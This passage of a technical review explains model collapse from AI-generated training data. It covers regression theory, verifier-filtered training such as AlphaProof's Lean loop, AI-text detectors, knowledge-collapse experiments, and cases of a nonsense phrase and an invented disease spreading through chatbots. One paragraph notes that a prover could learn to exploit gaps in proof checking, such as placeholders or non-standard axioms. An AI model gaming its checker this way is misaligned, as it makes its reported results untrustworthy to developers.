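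They analyse a single round of linear regression on mixed data. The real examples follow the true rule plus noise, and the synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule plus noise. Let $n$ be the total number of examples, $p_2$ the synthetic share, and $c^2$ the average squared difference between the two rules' answers. When $n$ is much larger than the number of inputs $d$, the error on real data is approximately

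$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p_2^2c^2$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which more data reduce. The second term arises because the fitted rule lies a fraction $p_2$ of the way from the true rule to the wrong one. This adds $p_2^2c^2$ to the squared error, however large $n$ is.

With 100 inputs, and with both $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ equal to 1, their full formula gives these errors:

| Training examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
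|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00020 | 0.010 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 0.010 |

A thousand times as many examples reduce the error by a factor of a thousand when all the data are real, but only halve it when 10 percent are synthetic. Even then, the error never rises as the data grow. If 1 percent of the data are synthetic, the error is almost the same as with real data alone at 10,000 examples, but the relative difference is large at ten million.

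The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the synthetic data. In the accumulation theorem for regression, models make errors only because their samples are finite. Making every batch larger therefore makes the first model more accurate, which brings its output closer to the truth and shrinks all later errors. In Dohmatob and colleagues' analysis, the synthetic rule stays wrong by the same amount however much data there is. They also study what happens as a single data set grows, whereas the accumulation theorem covers successive rounds.

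An August 2026 review by Xie and Hu still states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause model collapse. That is correct if collapse means slower gains from extra data, but it would mislead readers who take collapse to mean that each model is worse than the last.

Both assumptions fit part of the scientific record. Newer models may write more accurate papers than older ones, which would improve the synthetic data over time. But archives keep bad papers as well as good ones, so a false claim that a weak model wrote in 2023 remains in the record. Mistakes that many models share also behave like a wrong rule, because collecting more output from those models doesn't average the mistakes out.

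The evidence from language models is less clear than the formula. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple stories and a model's imitations of them. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra data. They expected the error to level off eventually, but the experiment did not establish that it does. The error did level off in small networks trained on handwritten digits.

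Kazdan and colleagues found that whether synthetic data helps depends on the amount of real data. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2 on fewer than about a thousand real examples, adding a similar number of synthetic ones lowered the loss. When they had more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always raised it. In some cases, removing all the synthetic data was more helpful than doubling the real data would have been.

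The benefit with few real examples may come from Gemma's earlier training on a far larger corpus, which could have given its output information that a few hundred examples lacked. He, Xu and Cheng (2025) argue in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* that synthetic data derived from a fixed batch of real data cannot contain more information than that batch, but Gemma's output also drew on its earlier training.

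### When people keep writing

The regimes so far begin with one batch of real data and never add another. In practice, people keep publishing new observations and ideas alongside the AI-written text. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, add a fresh batch of real data and a batch of the latest model's output in every round, and keep everything. They prove that the model then converges to the true distribution, at a speed that depends on two numbers:

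- $p$ is the model's own learning rate. With $n$ real examples and no synthetic data, its error is at most a constant times $n^{-p}$.
- $a$ is the share of real data in each round's new data.

After $t$ rounds, the distance between the model and the true distribution is at most a constant times

$$t^{-\min(p,\,a)}$$

with an extra factor of $\log t$ if $p$ and $a$ are equal. So the error falls at least as fast as this expression.

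When $p$ = 0.5, a common rate in statistics, four times as much data halves the error. If 80 percent of the new data are real, $a$ is 0.8 and $p$ is the smaller number, so the synthetic data don't change the exponent. Halving the bound then takes 4 times as many rounds, so the bound at round 10 would halve by round 40. If only 25 percent are real, $a$ is the smaller number and halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds, so the bound at round 10 would not halve until round 160.

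A rough calculation shows why the real share, $a$, ends up in the exponent. Old models were worse than the current one, and their output is still in the pool. If the error has been falling as $t^{-r}$, the average error of all the models so far is about $1/(1-r)$ times the current error. The next model inherits this average error through the synthetic share of the pool, $1-a$, so the inherited error is about $(1-a)/(1-r)$ times the current error. The error can keep falling at this rate only if that ratio is at most 1, which means $r$ can be no larger than $a$. With $a$ and $r$ both at 0.25, for example, the average error is about 1.33 times the current one, and three quarters of 1.33 is about 1.

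The same reasoning explains why accumulation without fresh data stops the decline but doesn't reverse it. As $a$ approaches zero, the exponent does too, so the bound barely falls.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a 125-million-parameter language model, which they fine-tuned for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text. With no real data, the variety of its output fell almost to zero. When each round included 10 percent fresh real data, the output stayed varied and the model's perplexity on unseen text kept falling.

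This is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't closely match what developers do. Each model continued from its predecessor's parameters, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no leading model trained this way. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the usual training method for language models, because its proof needs a distance between distributions that satisfies certain conditions, and the loss that language models minimise doesn't directly meet them. Wang and colleagues leave this case to future work.

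Developers sometimes cannot keep their old data, for instance because privacy law limits how long they may store it. He et al. analyse a loop in which the developer discards all old data and trains each new model on one fresh batch of real data plus output from the latest model. Giving the synthetic data limited weight works better than training on the fresh batch alone, because the model's output carries some information from the deleted real data. With equal amounts of each, the best weight for the real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. To apply any such weight, the developer must know which texts are synthetic.

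### Learning a flawed record faithfully

In these theorems, "real" data means data from the distribution that the model is supposed to learn. But published papers are not a perfect sample of the truth. Wang and colleagues prove that if the data treated as real come from a fixed biased distribution, training converges to that distribution just as quickly as it would to the correct one.

Suppose 100 laboratories test a treatment that does nothing. Five get a positive result by chance and publish it, while the other 95 publish nothing. A model that learns the published record perfectly will learn that the treatment works, even without any synthetic data. The model will also do well on unseen papers from the same literature, because those papers have the same bias, and none of the usual measures of collapse would reveal the error.

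The bias need not be a false claim. It can also be a gap, such as the failed proof attempts that mathematicians seldom publish.

Bias can also shrink over time, as researchers publish negative results or correct old errors. Wang and colleagues show that if the bias in new data falls as $t^{-q}$, the exponent in their bound is the smallest of $p$, $q$ and $a$. With $p = 0.5$, $a = 0.8$ and a slow correction rate of $q = 0.1$, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many rounds. More human-written text would not speed this up unless it was less biased.

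AI-written papers make the share of real data hard to measure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people and AI systems now write many research articles together, so the text is neither purely real nor purely synthetic. If an author publishes a model's false claim under a human name, a developer may count the paper as new real data and train a model on the error, even though real data are supposed to correct such errors.

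### How long collapse would take

Schaeffer and colleagues think replacement is unrealistic, but they estimate how long it would take to cause total collapse, in which every text is the same. In a loop that copies frequencies, the expected number of rounds is proportional to the number of items per round times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. Since public text amounts to roughly a quadrillion tokens, they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

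When there are many possible outcomes, their formula overstates the expected time. A standard result from population genetics is that the expected time is at most about twice the number of items per round, however varied the data are. With a quadrillion items per round, this hardly affects their conclusion.

The estimate is reassuring only about total collapse. Under replacement, a fact mentioned only once has the same 37 percent chance of being lost in one round whether the corpus contains a thousand texts or a trillion. The fact makes up a smaller share of a larger corpus, but the model also writes more texts, so the two effects cancel. Common material could therefore last for trillions of rounds while facts mentioned only once disappear within a few.

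Schaeffer and colleagues reach a similar judgement about the tail. They don't expect average loss to rise catastrophically or without limit if synthetic data accumulate beside real data. But they write that real tail data "will be lost, but how many and how quickly is unclear". They also point out that researchers have relied almost entirely on average loss to measure the effect of keeping old data, which leaves open how well accumulation protects rare material.

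### Whether released models show collapse

AI text has spread widely since these warnings began. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Xiangyu Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that it became about four times as common in top-ranked search results between 2023 and 2025. Meanwhile, indexes that combine many capability tests into one score kept rising through late 2026, and models produced proofs of famous conjectures. If AI text on the web were making each generation of models broadly worse, the scores should have fallen or at least levelled off. Released models therefore show no sign of collapse, if collapse means a large rise in average error.

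Scores could have risen even if the AI text did harm, because developers also used more computing power, selected their data more carefully and improved their training methods. Dohmatob and colleagues' formula describes this kind of harm, in which models keep improving but by less than they would have on real data alone.

Combined scores are also a poor measure of rare knowledge. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 10 depend on obscure facts. If an older model answered all 10 correctly and a new model misses them all but answers 50 more of the other questions correctly, the new model still scores 4 percentage points higher. Proving theorems is an even worse test of rare knowledge, since a model can find a new proof without remembering an obscure old method.

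A better test would ask successive models the same questions about rarely stated results and report those answers separately from the overall score. This still would not isolate the effect of AI-written text, because larger models tend to remember more. To measure the loss, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with recent AI-written text and one without, and compare what they know about rarely stated results.

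## How filters and proof checkers change the training loop

In the loops described so far, everything a model writes goes into the next training set. Developers can instead have the model write many candidate answers, check each one, and train only on those that pass. The check, or verifier, may be a test suite for code, an experiment or a proof assistant such as Lean.

Selecting which outputs to train on helps because the choice depends on something outside the model, whereas unchecked output reflects only what the model has already learned, plus chance. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices (five numbers that characterise each matrix), and counted an answer as right if it was within 1 percent.

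The model's first choice was right 20.2 percent of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right in 60.4 percent of cases. But when the researchers picked the candidate with the highest probability under the model, it was right only 19.2 percent of the time. The model's probabilities therefore didn't help identify the right answers among the candidates, but an ordinary program that calculates eigenvalues can do so easily.

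### How good the checker has to be

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate answers and 20 percent of them are right. A checker passes 90 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones. It keeps 180 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so about 69 percent of the answers it keeps are right.

In general, let $\phi$ be the share of right answers that pass and $\psi$ the share of wrong answers that pass. The check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $\phi/\psi$. That ratio is 9 in the example, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4. The same checker does much worse on hard problems, where few candidates are right to begin with:

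| Right before the check | Right after a good check (passes 90% of right, 10% of wrong) | Right after a weak check (passes 60% of right, 50% of wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 55% |
| 20% | 69% | 23% |
| 1% | 8% | 1% |

If the next model is right 69 percent of the time, a second round with the good checker would raise the share of right answers to 95 percent, provided the checker still catches wrong answers at the same rate. It may catch fewer, because the wrong answers in that model's training data are all ones that the checker accepted. If the model learns to make those particular mistakes, the checker will accept most of them again, and further rounds will add little.

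Feng and colleagues proved how good a checker must be in a simple case, where a model sorts items into two categories and trains only on generated labels that passed the check. Let $p$ be the share of generated labels that are wrong before the check. With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if $p$ is below

$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and gets everything wrong if $p$ is above it. The threshold is the point at which exactly half of the kept labels are right. For the good checker above it is 0.9, so a generator that is wrong 80 percent of the time is still usable. For the weak checker it is about 0.55, and the same generator is useless. With no check at all, the threshold is 0.5.

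Results on real tasks don't switch so sharply from perfect to useless. Feng and colleagues trained a new model on 10 million unchecked answers to the eigenvalue task, 50 times as many examples as the generator had learned from. The new model was less accurate than the generator, which is what they mean by collapse here. Filtering the answers with a perfect check nearly doubled the accuracy.

They also deliberately weakened the check to let some wrong answers through. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the generator once $p_\star$ reached about 0.65, which means passing every right answer and roughly 54 percent of the wrong ones. At that point only about a third of the kept answers were right, well short of the half that the theorem requires. This is probably because most wrong answers were near misses. Two thirds of the generator's first choices were within 2 percent of the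 truth, so training on them still taught the model something. The same may apply to false claims in papers, which can also be nearly right, but not to invented citations.

Their other experiment used news summaries, which have no single right answer. They trained Llama-2, an older Meta model, on an eighth of a collection of articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise every article. A model trained on the eighth of these generated summaries that shared the most words with the human ones beat a model trained on all the human summaries. But this filter needs a human summary of every article, so it wouldn't be available where synthetic data are most useful.

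They also tried two checks that don't need human summaries. Choosing summaries with the stronger model Llama-3 worked about as well as choosing at random. Llama-2's own probabilities worked better, possibly because they favoured examples that were easy to learn. A model that writes better is therefore not necessarily a better checker, because a checker's usefulness depends on how its errors relate to the generator's. All these experiments cover a single round of training, so they don't show the effect of repeated selection.

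A filter can also target drift instead of wrong answers. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, train a small network to select samples that pull each new estimate back towards one based on examples already labelled as good. They present this as a way to prevent collapse without the ever-larger samples that Xu and colleagues had shown to be necessary in an unfiltered loop. But their theorem assumes that the random error per round shrinks to zero. With a constant sample size, that happens only if the data lose their variety, so the theorem seems to let the sample size grow more slowly, but not stay constant. Their theory and tests also concern simple distributions, so they provide little evidence about text.

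### From a problem statement to an updated model

Mathematics has the best verifier, the proof assistant, and developers now train models on proofs it has accepted. In this method, often called expert iteration, they run the model on many problems, train it on the successful attempts, and repeat. *Compile to Compress* (2026) also has the model repair its failed proofs, then trains it on the repairs that worked.

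Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-documented large system of this kind. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe its training loop:

1. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It writes many versions of each, which gives about 80 million formal statements.
2. A scheduling program picks a statement and tells the prover either to prove it or to disprove it. It favours new statements and those that the prover solves only some of the time.
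3. The prover, a network with 3 billion parameters, suggests proof steps. Lean runs each one and rejects those that are invalid, while a search program explores the most promising branches.
4. Lean checks the finished proof again from the beginning, and a separate command confirms that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.
5. Accepted proofs and disproofs go into a store, and the system discards failed attempts.
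6. The network trains on batches that are 90 percent material from the store and 10 percent human-written proofs from Mathlib. The updated network then returns to step 2.

The human proofs in step 6 always stay in the training data, so the loop doesn't fully replace old data with new. A bad translation in step 1 also does little harm to training, because the result is still a formal statement worth trying to prove or disprove, even if it isn't the problem someone originally posed.

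Training used about 80,000 TPU-days (one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day). As training went on, Hubert and colleagues tested the network on competition problems they had kept out of training, with the same amount of search each time, and it solved more and more of them. By the end, it solved about 30 percent of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search. This is good evidence that the network learned something from its own checked proofs.

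For hard problems, AlphaProof can go through the loop again on hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem. The table shows the share of problems it solved, with the average computing time per problem:

| Test | Search alone, 12 TPU-hours | With training on variants, 50 TPU-days | With training on variants, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past IMO problems (no geometry) | 43.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% |
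| Putnam problems (undergraduate) | 39.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |

These gains of about 15 and 17 percentage points are harder to interpret because the longest training used 1,000 times as much computing as the longest search. Raising the search budget 360-fold, from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, had added 10.5 and 11.5 points. If that trend had continued, 1,000 times more search would have added about 12 and 13.5 points. Training may therefore have helped only slightly more than further search would have, although search might also have stopped helping.

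AlphaProof's scores are no longer the best. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), trained partly by the same kind of trial and error, solves 587 of the 672 problems in the full Putnam collection. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) solved 670 without further training by giving GPT-5.5, a general model, access to Lean and letting it keep revising each proof in response to the error messages. A checker can therefore improve a model's output even if nobody updates the model, and the accepted proofs could still be used to train a later one.

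### What a proof check leaves out

Lean can't check whether a statement means what people intended, so it doesn't catch translation errors. The final version of AlphaProof's translator correctly translated only 60 percent of 50 representative IMO problems, and only a third of the combinatorics problems among them. A proof of a mistranslated problem is fine as training data, but it becomes a false record if someone stores it as a solution to the original problem.

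Collections that experts maintain also contain mistakes. Moalla and colleagues' system found short disproofs of several statements in a public library of formal conjectures. One was the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians have known to be true since the 2000s. The system could disprove it because the formal version lacked a hypothesis. Hubert and colleagues found statements with contradictory assumptions in miniF2F, a widely used test set. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a prover can "solve" such a problem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

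People therefore still have to read the statements. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) estimate that with formal proof, people have to review a few dozen lines of definitions and theorem statements per publication. That is far less than a whole proof, but people could not review that much for each of 80 million training problems.

The software around Lean can have gaps too. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small, open system modelled on AlphaProof, whose prover used an interface that sometimes accepted invalid proofs. The system now exports every proof and checks it separately. According to *AIProver* (2026), Leanstral's training gives no reward for proofs that contain Lean's placeholder for a missing step or rely on non-standard axioms. Without such safeguards, a model could learn to exploit the gaps, and each round of training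 would reinforce that behaviour.

Lean would also accept a million trivial variations on a known identity, which would be redundant slop. AlphaProof avoids much of this because its problems come from people, who had some reason to pose them. Its scheduler also moves on from problems that have become easy. Hubert and colleagues say that how to teach an AI system which mathematics is interesting remains an open question.

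Selection can also narrow the range of methods. Suppose a model tries a standard method in 90 percent of its attempts and a rare one in 10 percent. The standard method works half the time, but the rare one works only a tenth of the time because the model has had little practice with it. Out of 1,000 attempts, 450 standard proofs and 10 rare ones pass, so the ratio of standard to rare rises from 9 to 1 among the attempts to 45 to 1 in the new training data. If the next model tries the methods in that proportion and succeeds at the same rates, the ratio becomes 225 to 1, so the rare method is disappearing even though every proof in the training data is correct.

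Some indirect evidence supports this. NanoProof's network often suggested the same step more than once, which left fewer options at 32 percent of the points in its search. When Kripner and Straka forced more variety in how each suggestion began, the system solved 2 percentage points more of the validation problems on a small search budget. This shows that a prover can solve fewer problems when its suggestions lose variety. But they didn't compare the methods in NanoProof's proofs before and after training, which would be the direct test. AlphaProof has some protection, since every batch includes human proofs and its search samples additional steps along promising branches.

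Most of science has no verifier like Lean. A computer can run a test suite or check a proof thousands of times a day, but finding out whether a drug works requires a trial. A second language model can read the paper cheaply, but it may judge only whether the claim is plausible. It could then be closer to the weak checker in the first table, which raised the share of right answers only from 20 to 23 percent. Current models are much better judges than Llama-3 was, but a checker that learned the same misconception as the generator from the same literature will still accept it.

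### Filtering papers and web text

Since no program can check most papers for truth, developers who want to keep bad AI text out of a training corpus often have to judge text by its source. The simplest way is to use text archived before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Such text contains almost no chatbot output, but it also lacks later discoveries and corrections, and fields that began after 2022 have no such archive.

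For newer text, a provenance record could state who or what wrote each document. This depends on authors being honest and is hard to apply when a person and a model wrote the text together. Xie and Hu list watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that a model leaves in its output, as another way to find and remove synthetic data. A watermark helps only if the model's developer added one.

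Detectors of AI-written text need no cooperation from authors. Many use the fact that language models tend to give such text a higher probability than human writing. Researchers also use detectors to estimate how much of a literature AI wrote. Mistakes about individual papers matter less for such estimates than in a training filter, where each false alarm removes a human-written text.

SynthSentry, a method from a group of independent researchers, scores whole batches of documents instead of single ones. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, measure how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequency of rare phrases falls off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. They expect AI text to have less variety, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement. They collect the three measurements in a list $f$ and calculate its distance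 from the average $\mu$ for text known to predate chatbots:

$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how much the measurements normally vary and how they vary together. The method flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

The researchers aimed for a false-positive rate of 5 percent. When they set the threshold from the same 15 documents that they had used to calculate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, they missed that target badly in several fields. A threshold from 100 separate documents came much closer:

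| Type of clean text | False positives, first threshold | False positives, separate documents |
|---|---|---|
| General web prose | 10.0% | 4.4% |
| News | 0% | 5.6% |
| Encyclopedic | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Legal contracts | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Clinical notes | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Source code | 7.8% | 6.7% |

Each figure comes from only 90 tests, so 4.4 percent means four false alarms, and the true rate could easily be twice as high. The researchers generated the "human" text from templates, except for the source code, and used a simpler substitute for the three language models. The table shows that a filter needs separate calibration for each field, but it doesn't give the error rate for real scientific papers.

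The evidence that SynthSentry catches AI text is equally thin. In tests with four small generators, an AI-written document scored higher than a clean one in 81 to 97 percent of pairs, but each test compared only 12 documents of each kind. Myakala and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested text from recursive training.

They also tested whether filtering helps the next model. They mixed documents containing eight invented facts with a large amount of AI-written or repetitive text, removed the highest-scoring batches, and trained a small model on the rest. The model learned nearly all the facts even without filtering, so the filter had little room to improve recall. When they removed 75 percent of the batches, recall fell from 100 to 75 percent with the repetitive text and from 88 to 63 percent with the AI-written text, because the filter had started to delete the facts.

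That risk is greatest for the tail, so a filter used to prevent model collapse could itself remove rare material. If a fact appears in only one clean batch, a filter with a 5 percent false-positive rate has about a 1 in 20 chance of discarding it. The chance is probably higher for unusual work, because SynthSentry's score measures distance in any direction. Text with an exceptionally rich vocabulary can score as high as text with a poor one. The researchers also warn that false alarms may affect non-native speakers and plain-language writing, neither of which they tested.

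### Why authorship is a poor stand-in for truth

Even a perfect detector would identify only who wrote a text. Authorship matters for variety, because a million accurate papers from one model may still repeat the methods it uses most. It is much less useful for judging whether the claims are true.

Consider an invented corpus of 800 papers by people, 90 percent of them sound, and 200 by AI, 70 percent of them sound. A perfect authorship filter removes all 200 AI papers and raises the sound share of the corpus from 86 to 90 percent. It discards 140 sound papers along with 60 unsound ones, and it keeps the 80 unsound papers that people wrote. The good checker from the earlier example, applied to every paper regardless of author, would keep 774 of the 860 sound papers and only 14 of the 140 unsound ones, so about 98 percent of the remaining corpus would be sound. Developers can already come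 close to this in mathematics by requiring a formal proof and reviewing the statement it proves, but in most other fields they would first have to find a checker that good.

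## How false and rare facts fare inside models

Where no good checker exists, false papers can reach AI models along with sound ones. Models can also lose rare but true facts. In both cases people may get fluent but wrong answers, which links model collapse to knowledge loss.

A wrong scientific answer can arise by three routes:

- Recursive training erases a rare fact from the model.
- A developer trains the model on a false paper. This route needs no loop.
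- A chatbot with access to a search engine finds a false paper and repeats it. The model itself doesn't change.

When a model loses a fact, the gap is rarely obvious, because the model's probabilities always add up to 1 and other answers gain whatever the correct one loses. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.6, a common mistake 0.3 and everything else 0.1. If training reduces the correct answer's probability to 0 and the rest keep their proportions, the mistake rises to 0.75, making the model more confident in it than it was in the correct answer.

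A false paper does the most damage on a subject that few others have written about. If five papers make a false claim and 995 contradict it, a model that repeats each position in proportion to the number of papers supporting it will make the false claim in about one of every 200 answers. If the five papers are the only ones on the subject, it will make the claim every time. The size of the whole corpus doesn't affect this calculation.

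Users can partly work out how an error arose by asking the same question with search switched off. If the error disappears, it probably came from search. If it remains, they can ask an older model. Erasure is more likely if the older model answered correctly and the new one's answer seems like a guess. A specific false claim that can be traced to a paper suggests false training data instead. Neither sign is conclusive, because models also produce false claims that have no source.

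### Fluent answers that get worse

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tested whether recursive training damages a model's knowledge before it damages its language. By "knowledge collapse" they mean that a model's factual accuracy falls while its fluency persists. They used a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters that already knew how to follow instructions. Each generation went through the same steps:

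1. Take 8,000 passages of 64 tokens each from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.
2. Keep some passages unchanged, and replace the others with 64-token continuations that the latest model writes.
3. Fine-tune on the mixture for half a pass.
4. Test the new model, then return to step 2.

The synthetic share was 25, 50 or 100 percent, and the longest runs lasted 15 generations. The test had 100 questions from each of five subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The subjects were global facts, world religions, high-school geography, high-school US history and high-school world history. The researchers dropped the letters A to D but still listed the four answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

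They divide the decline into three stages:

| Stage | Factual accuracy | Form of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| A: knowledge preservation | Reliable | Follows the instructions |
| B: knowledge collapse | Falling | Still well formed, often confident |
| C: instruction-following collapse | Near guessing (28% or less) | Incoherent |

With 25 percent synthetic text, the model reached stage B only in later generations. With 50 percent, it reached it around the middle of the run. With 100 percent, it reached stage B early and went on to stage C.

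One example is a history question about why the Spanish came to America. In the 25 percent run, the fourth-generation model correctly chose the expansion of Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.945. The sixth-generation model chose "Escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936 and added that the text explicitly stated this. In the 100 percent run, the sixth-generation model wrote a fragment about the "Holy Church of the Holy Cross" instead of an answer.

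The example illustrates the stages but is weak evidence for them. The question includes a historical passage to interpret, so it tests reading as well as memory. Generation 0 also answers correctly in two runs and incorrectly in the third, even though it is supposed to be the same unmodified model in all three.

A developer who looked at only two of the usual warning signs could have missed the decline in the 100 percent run. Perplexity on the model's own text stayed steady between generations 5 and 10, while perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose sharply. The other misleading measure, an automatic score for agreement with the correct answers, went up late in the run because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with those answers.

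Accuracy also depended on the format of the question. In US history with 50 percent synthetic text, it fell to the guessing level by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, by generation 7 when it gave only the question and lettered choices, and by generation 8 when it asked for a short answer. Part of the decline is probably a loss of the ability to use facts the model still stores, because the format should have made little difference if the facts were gone. The model's answers to a question about mudras, the hand gestures in Buddhist art, also suggest this, since they were wrong in generation 2, right in generations 4, 6 and 8, and wrong again in generation 10.

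The size of the format effect is unclear. Keisha and colleagues report average accuracies of 72, 58 and 41 percent for the three formats, but their plot of the same experiment shows accuracies below about 35 percent. Their table of statistical tests also implies a gap of at most about 7 percentage points between the best and worst formats, compared with 31 in the reported averages. If the plot is right, the model never scored much better than guessing, since random answers to 100 questions would score between 21 and 29 percent about two-thirds of the time.

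The experiment also lacks a run with no synthetic text. Fine-tuning on raw Wikipedia fragments could by itself make a model worse at following instructions. The faster decline at higher shares of synthetic text suggests that model output did additional harm, but it is impossible to tell how much without that run.

### Training on one subject

Keisha and colleagues also tested whether text about one subject protects a model's knowledge of that subject. They used software to select Wikipedia passages about religion, built a training set of the same size as before, and repeated the recursive training. The tests used the exam's questions on world religions:

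| Measure | General Wikipedia text | Text about religion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost per generation | 0.84 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Perplexity by the end | About 170 | About 35 |
| Variety of words (entropy) | Fell from 4.2 to 2.5 | Fell from 3.5 to 3.3 |

At those rates, the loss over 15 generations would be about 13 percentage points with general text and less than 1 with text about religion. The researchers call this a 15-fold improvement.

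That figure probably overstates what the method can do. When choosing passages, the software compared them with the exam questions, so the training text may have contained some of the answers. The statistical test uses 32 data points, which matches one score for each of 16 models (generations 0 to 15) in two runs. The results therefore don't show how much the outcome would vary if someone repeated the training.

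The researchers also tested the religion-trained models only on religion. Such a model might forget geography faster than one trained on general text. To protect rare facts this way, a developer would also have to know in advance which subjects those facts belong to, which is hardest for the obscure facts most at risk.

### From a small model to a frontier model

The result is hard to apply to the strongest current models. Each generation trains on about 256,000 tokens, or half a pass over 8,000 passages, whereas developers train large models on trillions of tokens. So little text is more likely to disturb how a model answers than to erase much of what it learned earlier.

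The outcome also depends heavily on whether each generation starts from the original model or from the previous generation's model. Keisha and colleagues describe fine-tuning "the base model" each time, but also describe a process that continues from one generation to the next, so it isn't clear whether changes to the parameters built up. *SIGMA* (2026) tests the two procedures separately on 1,000 short technology texts. When every generation restarted from the same original model, the variety of the output fell only mildly over 50 generations. Restarting is somewhat closer to how leading developers work, although the original model, like OPT-125M, had already learned from real text.

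In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as fragmented, because studies differ in scope and measures and lack standard tools. They are building software to run the whole recursive loop under comparable conditions. Myakala and colleagues nevertheless warn of a general danger that a contaminated model "reads as competent while getting steadily more wrong", although their own fine-tuning test showed no such loss of accuracy.

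The Gemma experiment supports the narrower conclusion that fluency and confidence are poor signs that a model still knows its facts. It doesn't measure how quickly frontier models lose facts. It also provides little evidence about rare facts, because it tested high-school history and geography, which are not rare knowledge. Larger models tend to keep more of the obscure facts, but they can also store obscure errors.

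### A phrase that began as a scanning error

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is an obscure error of this kind, a phrase that sounds technical but means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. During digitisation, software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in another.

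The phrase turned up again in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently through an unrelated mistake. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, could have produced the same nonsense in the papers' English captions and abstracts.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both released in 2024. In a version of GPT-3.5, the phrase appeared in each of the 17 most likely continuations.

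The researchers consider Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, the most likely source. GPT-3 trained on it, while GPT-2 and BERT did not. But GPT-3 also has about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it might have memorised more even from the same text.

The test shows that the models had learned the faulty passage, but not that they would suggest the phrase to someone writing a new paper. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase, and it had become more common in the 2020s. AI writing tools could explain the rise, but so could copying. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that research fraud investigators treat such a phrase as a "fingerprint" that suggests a paper mill, a business that sells ready-made papers. A mill that reuses old text could spread the phrase without using a model.

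Reviewers and editors at several journals also missed the phrase before a Russian chemist noticed it in a paper that the publisher later retracted. Elsevier first defended the phrase in one of its journals and eventually issued a correction.

A filter that keeps only text from before ChatGPT would not remove this error, since the bad scan and the two Iranian papers are older. A perfect detector of AI writing would not flag them either. As in the theorem on biased data, a model that learns this record more faithfully also learns its mistakes better.

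### An invented disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team put out two blog posts and two preprints about a disease they had invented. The disease, "bixonimania", was a discolouration around the eyes supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She describes the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

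Osmanovic Thunström listed the lead author at a fake university because she expected AI systems to treat universities as credible sources. But she planted clues for human readers. The author's name translates as "the Lying Loser". The methods section stated that the paper and its 50 participants were made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

Chatbots soon repeated the claim. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives examples from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

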